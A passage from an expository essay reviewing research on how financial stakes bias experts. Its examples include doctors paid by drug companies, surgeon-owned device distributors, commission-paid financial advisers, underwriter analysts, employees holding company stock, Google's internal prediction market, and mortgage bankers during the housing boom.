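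Here too, patients were usually more likely to receive the drug when the payment was larger. But payment size does not explain why the effect varied so much between drugs. Mitchell and colleagues think the clarity of the guidelines may matter. A prominent list of treatments to avoid includes the white-cell drugs for low-risk patients, and payments made no detectable difference there. The main guideline on denosumab was less direct, and the effect was largest for that drug. Two cases can't establish the pattern, but it fits the expectation that money has more influence when a judgment is open to doubt.

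### Surgeons who own the supplier

In a spinal fusion, a surgeon joins bones in the spine, usually by implanting screws, rods and plates. Some surgeons own shares in a physician-owned distributor, a company that sells these devices to hospitals. These surgeons often operate at the hospitals that buy from their company, so they earn more when they operate more.

For *Spinal Devices Supplied by Physician-Owned Distributors* (2013), the inspector general of the US health department surveyed the hospitals that performed a random sample of 1,000 spinal fusions billed to Medicare. Physician-owned distributors had supplied devices for 19% of the operations. In 2012, hospitals that bought from these distributors performed 131 spinal operations per 1,000 surgical patients, compared with 99 at the other hospitals in the sample. The report gives the difference as 28%, though its rounded rates imply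 32%.

The 28% is a poor estimate of what ownership does, because it compares different hospitals after the fact. The report also followed about 100 of the hospitals from six months before they began buying from surgeon-owned companies to six months after:

| Spinal operations per 1,000 surgical patients | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that began buying | 95 | 110 | 16% |
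| All hospitals | 57 | 60 | 5% |

The hospitals that began buying were already performing 67% more spinal surgery than average. If their surgery rate had then grown by 5%, as it did at other hospitals, it would have reached 100 operations per 1,000 patients. It reached 110, about 10% more than expected.

This 10% is an average over all the surgeons at a hospital, so it could understate the effect on the owners. If owners performed a third of the spinal surgery and nobody else changed, the owners would have had to operate about 30% more. It could also overstate the effect. A hospital that recruits a busy spinal surgeon who owns a distributor will begin buying from that company and perform more spinal surgery in the same year, even if the surgeon treats patients as before. HHS OIG did not determine what caused the growth or whether the operations were appropriate.

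It also found that operations with devices from surgeon-owned companies used fewer devices, 12.3 on average compared with 14.2 in other operations. This does not fit the simplest account of self-interest, in which surgeons paid by the device might be expected to implant more of them. Hospitals paid about the same for most types of device from these companies and $845 more for each spinal plate, although the companies claimed their devices were cheaper.

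The US Senate Finance Committee's *Hatch Releases Updated Report on Physician-Owned Distributorships* (2016) compared individual surgeons who owned distributors with other surgeons. The owners operated on a 44% larger share of the patients they saw and performed 94% more fusions in total. The first figure is more useful, since part of the second could come from seeing more patients.

Even the 44% figure doesn't account for why patients saw a particular surgeon. Doctors may refer people who probably need a fusion to surgeons known for doing them, and send milder cases elsewhere. Surgeons who already use many implants are also probably much more likely to become owners, since a surgeon who performs 200 fusions a year has ten times as much to gain from joining a distributor as one who performs 20. Comparing the same surgeons before and after they became owners would remove much of this problem,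 but the committee's summary reports no such comparison.

### Reciprocity and self-interest

There are two main theories of why money would bias a doctor, and they make different predictions about very large stakes.

The usual explanation for the influence of small gifts is reciprocity, the sense that one ought to return a favour. Katz, Caplan and Merz (2003), in *All Gifts Large and Small*, argue from social science research that gifts of negligible value can influence people in ways they don't always notice. They therefore object to guidelines that ban expensive gifts but allow pens and coffee. According to an article on Healthy Skepticism's site, a drug company also determines how the doctor can repay the favour, since the doctor can offer only prescriptions for its products in return.

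If reciprocity were the whole explanation, the effect would rise steeply with the first small gift and then level off. A doctor who feels obliged after a $20 lunch would not feel 50,000 times as obliged after a $1 million gift. The effect would also depend on who gave the money. Shares bought on the open market should produce no bias, because the buyer owes the company no favour. Shares that an employer grants as a reward might produce some, along with the loyalty that a salary can create.

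If bias comes from self-interest, it should depend on how much the expert stands to gain from a particular answer. For a shareholder, that gain is the value of the holding multiplied by the percentage change in the share price that the answer would cause. An expert who owns $1 million of shares in a large company gains $1,000 if a favourable report raises the price by 0.1%. An expert who owns $100,000 of shares in a company with one product gains $20,000 if a favourable report raises the price by 20%, so the smaller holding should cause more bias. On this account, a lunch that a doctor has already eaten should cause hardly any bias.

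Neither theory explains all the evidence. Reciprocity explains why payments under $20 had an effect, and perhaps why it faded, but the sales talk that comes with the meal could also explain both. Self-interest explains why surgeons who profit from each operation might operate more, and why larger payments are associated with more prescribing, but it can't easily explain the effect of the meals. Both theories may well be right, with reciprocity producing a small effect as soon as there is a relationship and self-interest producing one that grows with what the expert stands to gain.

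### From meals to fortunes

Bias can't be proportional to money over the whole range of payments. Three lunches worth about $50 together were associated with a 7.6% rise in spending on a drug. At that rate, $5,000 would be associated with a 760% rise, and no study of fees has found anything close to that.

The effect of payments on prescribing seems to grow more slowly than the payments themselves. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite a study of blood thinners by Agha and Zeltzer, in which small payments raised prescribing by about 10% and large ones by 65%. If those payments were about the size of the average meal ($16) and the average larger payment ($1,239) in Open Payments, then 77 times as much money had 6.5 times the effect. On a curve through those two points, every tenfold increase in money multiplies the effect by about 2.7.

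But this curve can't be extended to very large payments either. At $1 million it would predict a rise in prescribing of more than 1,000%, so a doctor with 20 patients on a drug would soon have about 250. Most doctors would run out of suitable patients long before that, and would also risk being noticed. Many expert judgments leave even less room for an increase, because many disinterested experts would already give the favourable answer.

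The curve must therefore flatten somewhere between a few thousand dollars and a few million, but the research on doctors has almost no data in that range. Open Payments contains very few large payments, and the distributor studies reported how often surgeons operated but not how much they earned from their shares.

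## Financial advisers and share analysts

Many financial advisers earn a commission only when a client buys what they recommend. That gives them a more direct stake than a doctor whom a drug company pays for a talk, since the doctor is paid whether or not they go on to prescribe the drug. Some financial firms have records of what their advisers buy for themselves, which researchers can compare with the advice.

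### How commissions reward a recommendation

Much of the evidence concerns mutual funds, which pool many people's money and invest it. An actively managed fund employs somebody to pick investments, while an index fund holds a whole market and usually charges much less. Most financial economists think ordinary investors do better with index funds after costs.

A 2017 draft of *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero) describes the usual terms in Canada. With one common type of fund, the fund company pays a sales commission of about 5% of what the client invests, then about 0.5% a year for as long as the client stays. A client who invests C$50,000 brings in C$2,500 at once and C$250 a year. Advisers keep about 78% of this, or C$1,950 of the first payment, and their firms keep the rest. A fund without sales charges pays no sales commission. Clients ultimately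 pay for all this through the fees that the fund deducts from their savings.

A client who sells this type of fund within about five to seven years pays a penalty. Once the penalty expires, the adviser can move the client to a new fund and earn another commission. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015) found that advisers did move clients to new funds in this way, almost always into one of the same style. The client gained nothing obvious, so these trades are good evidence that some advisers knowingly put their own pay first.

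### Actors who posed as clients

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, had trained auditors present different investment portfolios to advisers. The differences between these portfolios help to distinguish the client's interest from the adviser's. Some auditors appeared to chase returns by buying whatever had recently done well, a habit that tends to hurt investors but generates sales. Others held a lot of stock in a single company, so the adviser could both help the client and earn a commission by suggesting a wider mix. Clients who already held cheap index funds had little reason to change, but the adviser would earn more if they did.

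The advisers encouraged clients who were chasing returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client started with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. In both cases, the advisers tended to give the advice that earned them more, against the client's interest. But an adviser who sincerely believed that a skilled manager can beat the market would have given much the same advice, and a stranger can't tell from a conversation whether an adviser believes this.

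### Annuities before and after a proposed duty to clients

A variable annuity is a retirement product that combines investment funds with insurance, and insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimate that sales of variable annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

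In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule to curb conflicts of interest in retirement accounts by requiring brokers to meet a fiduciary standard, a duty to put the client's interests first. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that sales of all variable annuities fell by 19% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, from $32 billion to $26 billion. Sales of the high-expense ones fell by 52%, which left them about 41% lower than if they had fallen by only 19% ($48 rather than $81 for every $100 of earlier sales).

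The department issued its final rule only in April 2016, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018, so most of this fall happened before anybody had to comply. That suggests brokers had not been selling expensive annuities purely because they thought them best for clients. But the comparison covers a single year, and the whole market was shrinking. Brokerage firms may also have withdrawn expensive products to avoid lawsuits, in which case sales could fall without any broker changing their mind. Egan and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that pay affected what clients bought, but weaker evidence about what brokers believed.

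### Analysts whose bank sold the shares

Share analysts publish opinions on whether investors should buy a company's shares. Many work for investment banks, which also earn large fees from underwriting, or managing a company's first sale of shares to the public. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, describe how the two businesses can conflict. An analyst who helped to attract underwriting business could earn a bonus two to four times as large as one who did not. They quote a Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, which set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

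Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and found 360 analyst recommendations on them over the following year. Only three were to sell, and none came from the lead underwriter. Of the 214 recommendations to buy, 112 came from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. The table shows the average return on the recommended shares minus the return on companies of similar size.

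| Period | Underwriter's analyst | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | 4.1% |
| Three days around it | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| From the recommendation to three months later | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| From the recommendation to 12 months later | −5.3% | 13.1% |

After a year the gap was 18 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because individual share prices vary so much, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The underwriting bank had examined the company closely before the sale, which could have given its analysts an advantage. *Conflict or Credibility*, a defence of the old system, argues that conflicted research let banks pass on good news that was too legally risky to state directly. If so, the shares that the underwriter's analysts recommended should have beaten those that other analysts recommended, but they did much worse.

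Another possibility is that some banks employ worse analysts. Michaely and Womack checked this by comparing each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14 major banks, the shares of other banks' clients did better.

Selection is harder to rule out. Suppose five banks' analysts honestly value a company at $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12 a share, and the true value is $10. The company hires the bank whose analyst said $12. The underwriter's analyst is now 20% too optimistic and the other four are slightly too pessimistic on average, even though every estimate was honest. Every bank would tend to win the clients it overrated, so the comparison within banks doesn't remove this problem. Underwriters also tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, which looks like an attempt to support the price, but an analyst who still believed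 in the original valuation would also see a lower price as a reason to buy.

The comparison group also has a stake because, as Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, analysts face pressure over companies that their bank hopes to win as clients. If this pressure made the comparison analysts somewhat too favourable, the gap understates the total bias.

Investors could find out which bank had underwritten an offering, but they seem to have discounted its analysts' advice only a little. Share prices initially rose 1.7 points less after an underwriter's recommendation than after other analysts' recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance. But over the following year, the shares recommended by underwriters did 18 points worse. People who know about a conflict may still not know how much to allow for it.

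These analysts' stake was mostly a bonus for helping the bank win business, and they could collect it even if the shares later fell. An analyst who owned the shares would lose money in that case, so Michaely and Womack's figures can't be used to estimate how much owning shares biases an analyst.

### Advisers who bought the same funds for themselves

The audit study could not determine whether advisers believed their own advice. In the published version of *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this by looking at advisers' own savings. Two Canadian firms gave them records of more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients from 1999 to 2013. Most advisers kept a personal account at their firm, which clients could not see unless the adviser chose to show them. The advisers earned commissions of the kind described above, and Canadian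 law did not require them to put clients first.

If advisers recommended expensive funds only for the commission, they should have avoided those funds themselves. Instead they bought much the same things:

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual fee of funds bought | 2.35% | 2.44% |
| Share of money in index and similar funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Past-year performance rank of funds bought (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
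| Yearly turnover in ordinary accounts | 34% | 52% |

The fee figures come from the published article and the other figures from the 2017 draft. Advisers chased returns slightly more and traded considerably more than their clients did.

Both groups earned about 3% a year less than a benchmark mix of broad market investments with similar risk, or about C$1,700 a year on the average client account of C$55,300. Before fees, neither group's returns differed detectably from the benchmark, so fees accounted for most of the shortfall. The benchmark has no costs, so real index funds would also have fallen slightly short of it.

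The resemblance extended to individual purchases. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45% chance that at least one of their clients also bought it for the first time that month. For randomly chosen clients of other advisers, the chance was never above 4%.

To test whether clients had simply chosen advisers who already shared their tastes, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Most of those who stayed with the firm moved as a group to the same new adviser, so they mostly hadn't chosen that adviser themselves. Before the move, about 1% of a client's purchases matched something the future adviser was buying at around the same time. Afterwards the share more than quadrupled. So advisers led their clients into the funds they were buying themselves.

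### Were the advisers keeping up appearances?

An adviser might hold expensive funds so they can tell clients they own them too. Buying a few bad funds for a small personal account could be worthwhile if it persuaded a hundred clients to buy them. Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this explanation in four ways.

More than 400 advisers in the study stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm. With no clients left to persuade, they still bought actively managed funds that had recently done well. Compared with others of the same type, these funds were as expensive as the ones they had bought before. The former advisers also traded more than they had during their careers.

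Advisers with large personal savings relative to their clients' savings, for whom the pretence would cost most, resembled their clients more closely than other advisers did. The correlation between adviser and client return chasing was 0.36 among advisers with the largest relative portfolios, compared with 0.11 among those with the smallest.

Advisers also bought funds that no client bought, and these were more expensive and riskier than their clients' funds. Advisers who were only pretending to believe in their own advice would have had no reason to buy them. If advisers had copied their clients' portfolios exactly, they would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year.

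Some advisers had accounts at the firm before they began advising. They were already chasing returns and buying expensive funds then, slightly more than they did afterwards.

Together, these tests make it very unlikely that advisers gave poor advice mainly because they were knowingly exploiting their clients. Comparing what experts do for themselves with what they do for clients can also reveal exploitation. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study by Levitt and Syverson, which found that American estate agents left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them at higher prices. The tests don't rule out exploitation in individual trades, though, since switching clients to a new fund when a sales penalty expired benefited only the adviser.

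So a clear conflict of interest can exist alongside bad advice without having caused it through dishonesty. Most of the Canadian advisers were not cheating, even though they had a financial reason to recommend expensive funds, they recommended them, and the funds did badly. The sincere advisers still lost their clients about 3% a year.

### Where the advisers' beliefs came from

Pay could still have influenced the advice without anybody lying, but the Canadian data provide less evidence on this. In the 2015 paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4% of the variation in clients' return chasing. Adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2%. They concluded that beliefs mattered more than conflicts of interest.

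That comparison can only detect effects that differ between advisers. Commissions would explain none of the differences between advisers if they pushed everyone toward expensive funds by the same amount. Detecting that effect would take a comparison group of advisers who work without commissions, but nearly everyone in this sample worked under the same system.

Advisers may have come to believe in active management because the belief was comfortable and profitable, which would be motivated reasoning. But those who had accounts before they became advisers already invested in the same way, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence is weaker if some of them already worked at the firm in other jobs, as they may have, and others had probably learned these habits as clients of an adviser. Commissions could also help to preserve a mistaken belief that they did not create. Advisers'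 habits hardly changed over ten years, although they had every opportunity to notice that their funds were lagging. They kept investing this way after leaving, which shows that they really held the belief, but commissions could still have produced it.

Training by the firms seems a less likely explanation. If firms had taught advisers to prefer expensive funds, the advisers' behaviour should have changed in the first few years, but Linnainmaa and colleagues found no such change.

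Selection fits the evidence better. Someone who believes in buying a few index funds and holding them has little reason to become an adviser, so the profession attracts people who believe in picking funds. Firms that depend on commissions also have a reason to hire such people. Linnainmaa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, in which the conflict of interest is between the firm and its clients, and each adviser is honest. Drug companies similarly funded the heart researchers whose methods already suited them.

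Linnainmaa and colleagues studied advisers at two firms, who may not be typical of advisers elsewhere. They disclose that five financial institutions supplied data and C$55,000 in research support to the university where one of them then worked, and that another of the researchers was a partner at an investment firm. The industry has reason to welcome the finding that commissions do not make advisers dishonest, but not the finding that its clients lose 3% a year.

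Whether advisers believe their own advice affects what a ban on commissions could achieve. In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because an adviser who buys expensive funds with their own money would keep recommending them if paid a flat fee. If firms had been hiring advisers who believe in these funds because such advisers sell more, advice would improve only gradually, as advisers with other views replaced them.

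## Employees and bankers whose wealth was in their own firm

The Canadian advisers bought the funds they recommended, and their own savings suffered along with their clients'. Employees who own shares in their employer have more at risk, because one collapse can take both their job and their savings. They also see more of the company than outsiders do, so they might notice trouble early and say so, or at least sell. They might also do none of this, because people who would lose a lot if a company failed have a reason not to believe that it will.

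### Retirement savings in company shares

Many American workers save for retirement in a 401(k) plan, which invests part of their pay in funds they pick from a list. At large companies the list often includes the company's own shares. Many employers also add a contribution, called a match, and some pay it in shares. According to NBER's *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (2003), 401(k) plans held $1.97 trillion in 2001.

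Investing much of one's retirement savings in an employer's shares is hard to justify financially. A fund that holds the whole market loses little when one company fails. Workers at Enron, WorldCom and Polaroid who held mostly their employer's shares lost much of their retirement savings when those companies collapsed, and many also lost their wages.

The economist Shlomo Benartzi studied why employees put retirement savings into their own company's shares in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001). Employees put 10.4% of the contributions they controlled into company shares at the companies whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years, compared with 39.7% at the companies whose shares had done best. If employees had been using what they knew about the business, the companies they favoured should have gone on to do better than the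 others, but they did not. Benartzi also reported a survey in which only about one respondent in six thought their employer's shares were riskier than the stock market. A single company's shares are nearly always riskier than the market, so most of the others were wrong.

These employees seem to have judged their company by its past share price, which was public. This mistake does not necessarily come from having a stake, since investors with no connection to a company also chase past returns, as the advisers and their clients did with funds.

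Strong past returns don't always lead employees to put more money into their company's shares, either. *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) covers 94,191 plan members. As in Benartzi's study, members directed more of their new contributions into company shares after the shares had done well. But when they rearranged money already in their accounts, they tended to move it out of company shares after a rise. If a rising price simply made employees more confident, they should have moved existing money into the shares too.

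The rules of a 401(k) plan can also lead employees to hold a lot of company stock without any optimism about the company. In *Investor Behavior and the Purchase of Company Stock in 401(K) Plans*, Liang and Weisbenner (2002) could not reject the hypothesis that members split their contributions evenly across the options offered. A member with four options would then put 25% into company stock, and a member with ten would put in 10%, even if both had the same opinion of their employer.

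Liang and Weisbenner also found that members whose employer paid the match in shares did not buy fewer shares themselves to make up for it. Suppose a worker contributes $6,000 a year and the employer adds $3,000 in shares. A worker who wants a third of the total in company shares doesn't need to buy any. If they still put a quarter of their own money into the shares, half of the $9,000 ends up there. Some workers seem to take an employer's decision to match in shares as a hint that the shares are a good investment.

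Employees may also buy their employer's shares out of loyalty, or because it is the only company among their investment options that they know well. A large holding is therefore weak evidence about what an employee believes, or about whether the holding shaped that belief. Surveys of beliefs are better evidence, but respondents have no reason to think hard about their answers.

### Pay in shares and options

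Companies decide who receives shares as well as how many. In *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (2007), Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter start from the puzzle of why companies give stock options to junior employees. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the share price rises. Options are a poor way to motivate junior employees, whose work hardly affects the share price. Options should also be an expensive way to pay these employees, because someone who can't spread the risk should value an option at less than it costs the company to grant.

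Bergman and Jenter argue that some employees overvalue their company's shares, which makes options a cheap way to pay them. In their model, this works even though employees could buy shares on the stock market instead, if they prefer options to ordinary shares or if the shares are themselves overpriced. Consistent with this, they found that companies granted options widely when their employees were likely to be too optimistic, for example after the shares had risen.

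If they are right, equity goes to people who were already optimistic about the company. Suppose a company offers $100,000 in cash plus shares that investors value at $50,000, and a rival offers $140,000 in cash. A candidate who thinks the shares are worth half that values the first offer at $125,000 and goes to the rival, while one who thinks they are worth double values it at $200,000 and accepts. A year later, a survey would find that the company's shareholding employees think more highly of it than similar people elsewhere do, even though owning the shares hasn't changed anyone's opinion.

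### Betting on the company at Google

Google ran an internal betting market that shows more directly what employees thought would happen (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz 2008, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*). Every quarter from April 2005, the company opened 25 to 30 questions, such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use Gmail. Employees were given an artificial currency to buy claims that paid one unit if a particular answer proved right. A price of 0.46 meant that traders as a group gave the answer a 46% chance. At the end of the quarter, the currency was converted into raffle tickets for $10,000 of prizes. By September 2007, 1,463 employees had traded.

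The prices were fairly accurate overall but leaned towards good news. On questions with two possible answers, traders priced the one better for Google at 46% on average, but it came true only about 20% of the time, weighted by trades. Questions with five answers showed much less of this bias. Across all the questions that Cowgill and colleagues could classify as good or bad for Google, traders overpriced good news by about 10 percentage points.

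Google's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the bias was largest. This makes it less likely that the apparent bias only reflects Google having worse luck than a reasonable person would have expected.

The bias appeared only in questions about things that Google's own staff controlled, such as finishing a project or opening an office. It did not appear in questions about demand for Google's products or about outside events. This counts somewhat against the idea that owning shares makes people think well of the company in general, because demand for its products surely mattered more to the share price than when an office opened. People are often too optimistic about their own deadlines, whether or not they own shares.

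*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a later draft of the research, looks at who made the optimistic trades. Members of the team that a question was about, and their friends, were more likely to bet on good news. They may have believed in the project or wanted managers to see a high price on the company's intranet, and neither motive requires owning shares. New recruits were also more optimistic than average, while longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money from their trades.

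New recruits at Google were more optimistic than longer-serving staff, which suggests that optimism did not grow with the size of an employee's financial gain. Google paid many employees partly in shares and options, and those who had joined before the price tripled would generally have gained much more than recent arrivals. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that recruits, most of whom came straight from university, did not yet know how to read the company's targets. Google advised its staff to set goals that they would meet only 65% of the time, and a newcomer could easily mistake a goal for a forecast. The comparison is only suggestive because the researchers had no data on how many shares each person held.

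When Google's share price rose 2% in a day, a typical move, prices for good-news outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, but the effect was gone two days later. It should have lasted if real good news had lifted both the share price and the prospects of Google's projects, or if it came from employees being richer, since they were still richer two days later. Cowgill and Zitzewitz therefore attribute it to swings in mood across the company. Owning shares might make such swings stronger, since an employee with $100,000 in shares gains $2,000 on a day like that. Testing this would require comparing employees with large and small holdings on the same day.

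By the end of the period the optimism had essentially disappeared, even though the shares employees already held were worth far more than at the start. More experienced traders had learned to profit by betting against the optimists, and unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. The questions also had clear answers within three months, so overly hopeful traders soon found out they were wrong. Few of the other judgments in this literature get such quick, clear feedback.

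Even at the start, some forecasts were pessimistic. A senior executive told a company meeting that Google had failed to fill an important post for six quarters in a row, and that the company's prediction market had forecast each failure. The executive joked about being shocked by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google changed its plans for the post and filled it that quarter. Employees with a stake in the company had given an accurate warning through a market price instead of in a meeting with their manager.

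Results from other companies were mixed. The published article, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), also titled *Corporate Prediction Markets*, covers Google, Ford and a basic-materials company that the 2013 draft identifies as Koch Industries. Ford employees were far too optimistic about which new car features would appeal to customers, though the researchers could use only 15 days of trading. At Koch, 57 hand-picked employees bet mostly on outside events such as commodity prices and showed almost no bias. The research has its own conflict of interest, because Cowgill helped to set up Google's markets as an employee and later received financial support and data from the company. That might favour the conclusion that the markets worked well, but it doesn't obviously favour the finding that Google's staff were too optimistic.

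### Mortgage bankers who bought houses

Google employees who forecast wrongly in the company's market lost a few raffle tickets, but people who traded mortgages for a living during the American housing boom could lose their jobs and a large part of their wealth. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, a practice called securitisation. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. The fall destroyed much of the value of those claims and helped cause the financial crisis of 2008.

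After the crash, many people thought that the bankers had known it was coming and carried on for their bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own money, much as Linnainmaa and colleagues did with the Canadian advisers. A banker who expected a crash would have had no reason to buy a second house. House purchases are also better evidence than trades in the bank's own shares, which loyalty can influence.

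Cheng and colleagues drew 400 middle managers from the registration list for the securitisation industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They were mostly vice presidents and managing directors at investment banks, mortgage lenders and investment funds, and many had the job of valuing mortgage securities. Public records showed each property these managers had owned, with dates and often prices.

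They compared the managers with two groups of 400 people who had no special knowledge of housing. The first group were share analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, though their income rose less than the managers'. The second group were lawyers who did not specialise in property and were the same age and in the same places as the managers. The table shows how many homes each group bought and sold per 100 homeowners. Purchases are second homes and moves to a more expensive house. Sales are homes that the owner sold without buying another.

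| Per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Purchases, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Purchases, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sales, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sales, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sales, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Over the three years, the managers made about 29 purchases for every 100 homeowners, compared with 22 for the analysts and 20 for the lawyers. They also sold fewer homes than either group. After adjustment for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the difference in purchases was statistically clear only for the comparison with analysts in 2005. The data are therefore moderate evidence that the managers were more optimistic than other well-paid people, and much stronger evidence that they were no more cautious, since they bought more than both other groups in every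 year of the boom.

The pattern was stronger where the bubble was larger. House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% and then fell by more than 40%, while New York's rose by 110% and fell by 20%. In 2004 and 2005, managers made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts did in southern California, and about 5 more in the New York area. If professional knowledge had protected anybody, the effect should have been clearest in California. However, the California comparison includes only 52 people.

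### How the bankers' houses performed

Cheng and colleagues used local price indices to calculate the return on each person's houses from 2000 to 2010, and compared it with what the person would have earned by keeping whatever they owned in 2000. All three groups would have done better by not trading. After adjustment for age, the managers' return was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'. Of this, 1.7 points came from the houses they already had in 2000 and 2.7 from their later trades. The difference between the managers and the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance. The calculation assumes that nobody borrowed to buy, so the managers' real losses were probably larger.

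Managers who earned their living by persuading investors to buy mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse on their trades than those who worked for the buyers. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, did 6.7 points worse than those at the firms whose shares held up best.

One would expect this if people whose pay depended on rising house prices came to believe that prices would keep rising. One would also expect it if people who already believed in housing were drawn to selling mortgages, and firms with many such people bought the most bad loans. The data include neither the managers' shareholdings nor their opinions before they joined, so they can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

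### Other explanations for the purchases

Bankers' pay rose sharply in these years, and people who earn more tend to buy houses even if they think prices are high. The average income of managers when they bought a home rose 37%, from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it, compared with 16% for the analysts. A manager who expected the boom to end would have spent cautiously relative to that income. But the average ratio of home price to income rose slightly among the managers, from 3.2 to 3.4, much as it did among the analysts. The income figures come from mortgage applications, which can leave out some forms of pay, and cover only some of the buyers.

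The managers do not seem to have bought houses expecting somebody else to bear the loss. An owner who borrows nearly the whole price can sometimes walk away from the loan if the house loses its value. But the managers borrowed about 80% of the price, as the other groups did, and they were not especially likely to buy in states where lenders can't pursue a borrower's other assets. Cheng and colleagues could not observe whether the managers also bet against housing in the financial markets. Doing so was difficult and expensive at the time, and somebody who expected a crash could more easily have avoided buying a second home.

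Some people in the industry did see problems. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quoted in an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2013), wrote that "many knowledgeable executives saw trouble and managed to avoid the train wreck". Lawsuits uncovered emails in which traders described mortgage securities as garbage, and one trader wrote a song parody in 2005 that mentioned a looming housing bubble.

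The average could hide a minority of managers who expected a crash. If a fifth of them had expected one and bought nothing in 2005, the others would have needed to buy about 15 homes per 100 owners to produce the 12 in the table, which is quite possible. A manager could also have known that a particular bundle of loans was bad without expecting house prices to fall nationwide, and so could have sold the bundle and still bought a house in good faith. The managers were not poor borrowers themselves, so their own home purchases are not evidence of what they thought about loans to people with bad credit.

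Cheng and colleagues also leave open whether anyone could have identified the bubble from the evidence available at the time. If disinterested experts would have missed it too, the managers were wrong but not biased. The comparison with the analysts and lawyers only partly settles this question, since those groups were not examining mortgage data every day.

### Chief executives who kept their shares

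The managers' stake in housing came mostly through their jobs, but bank chief executives had a more direct stake because they had large holdings of their own bank's shares. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that these executives did not reduce their holdings before or during the crisis and lost very large sums as a result. If owning shares made executives careful, banks whose chief executives' interests were closest to shareholders' should have done better in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they did, and some evidence that they did worse.

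On this reading, the executives believed that their banks were sound and lost heavily when they turned out to be wrong. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann dispute this in *The Wages of Failure* (2010), a study of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which both collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the top executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman in cash bonuses and share sales, well above the value of the shares they had held at the start. They finished the period ahead, while long-term shareholders lost nearly everything.

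The two accounts differ partly because they measure losses from different starting points. Suppose an executive owns $100 million of shares in 2000, sells $120 million over the next seven years, and still has $200 million in 2007 because the price has risen and the bank has granted more shares. If the bank then fails, the executive has lost $200 million since 2007 but is $20 million better off than in 2000. By either measure, the executive had a large stake in the bank until it failed.

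Somebody who has already taken out more money than they started with can afford to risk the rest. In *Bank Executive Compensation and Capital Requirements Reform* (2011), Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton examined what the chief executives of 14 of the largest American financial institutions bought, sold and lost between 2000 and 2008. They mostly agreed with Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann.

Neither selling nor keeping shares is clear evidence of what an executive believed. Someone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to sell some every year, however confident they are, while a worried chief executive may keep their shares because a large sale would alarm investors.

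Peter Cziraki found in *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* that, from about the middle of 2006, insiders at banks with heavy exposure to housing sold more of their shares than insiders at other banks. House prices were starting to turn then, so these insiders may have been reacting to public news. Still, their sales suggest that some senior bankers were worried well before 2008, and possibly well before the public was. Regulators required them to disclose the sales, but the bankers did not warn anybody.

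### Did exposure cause the optimism?

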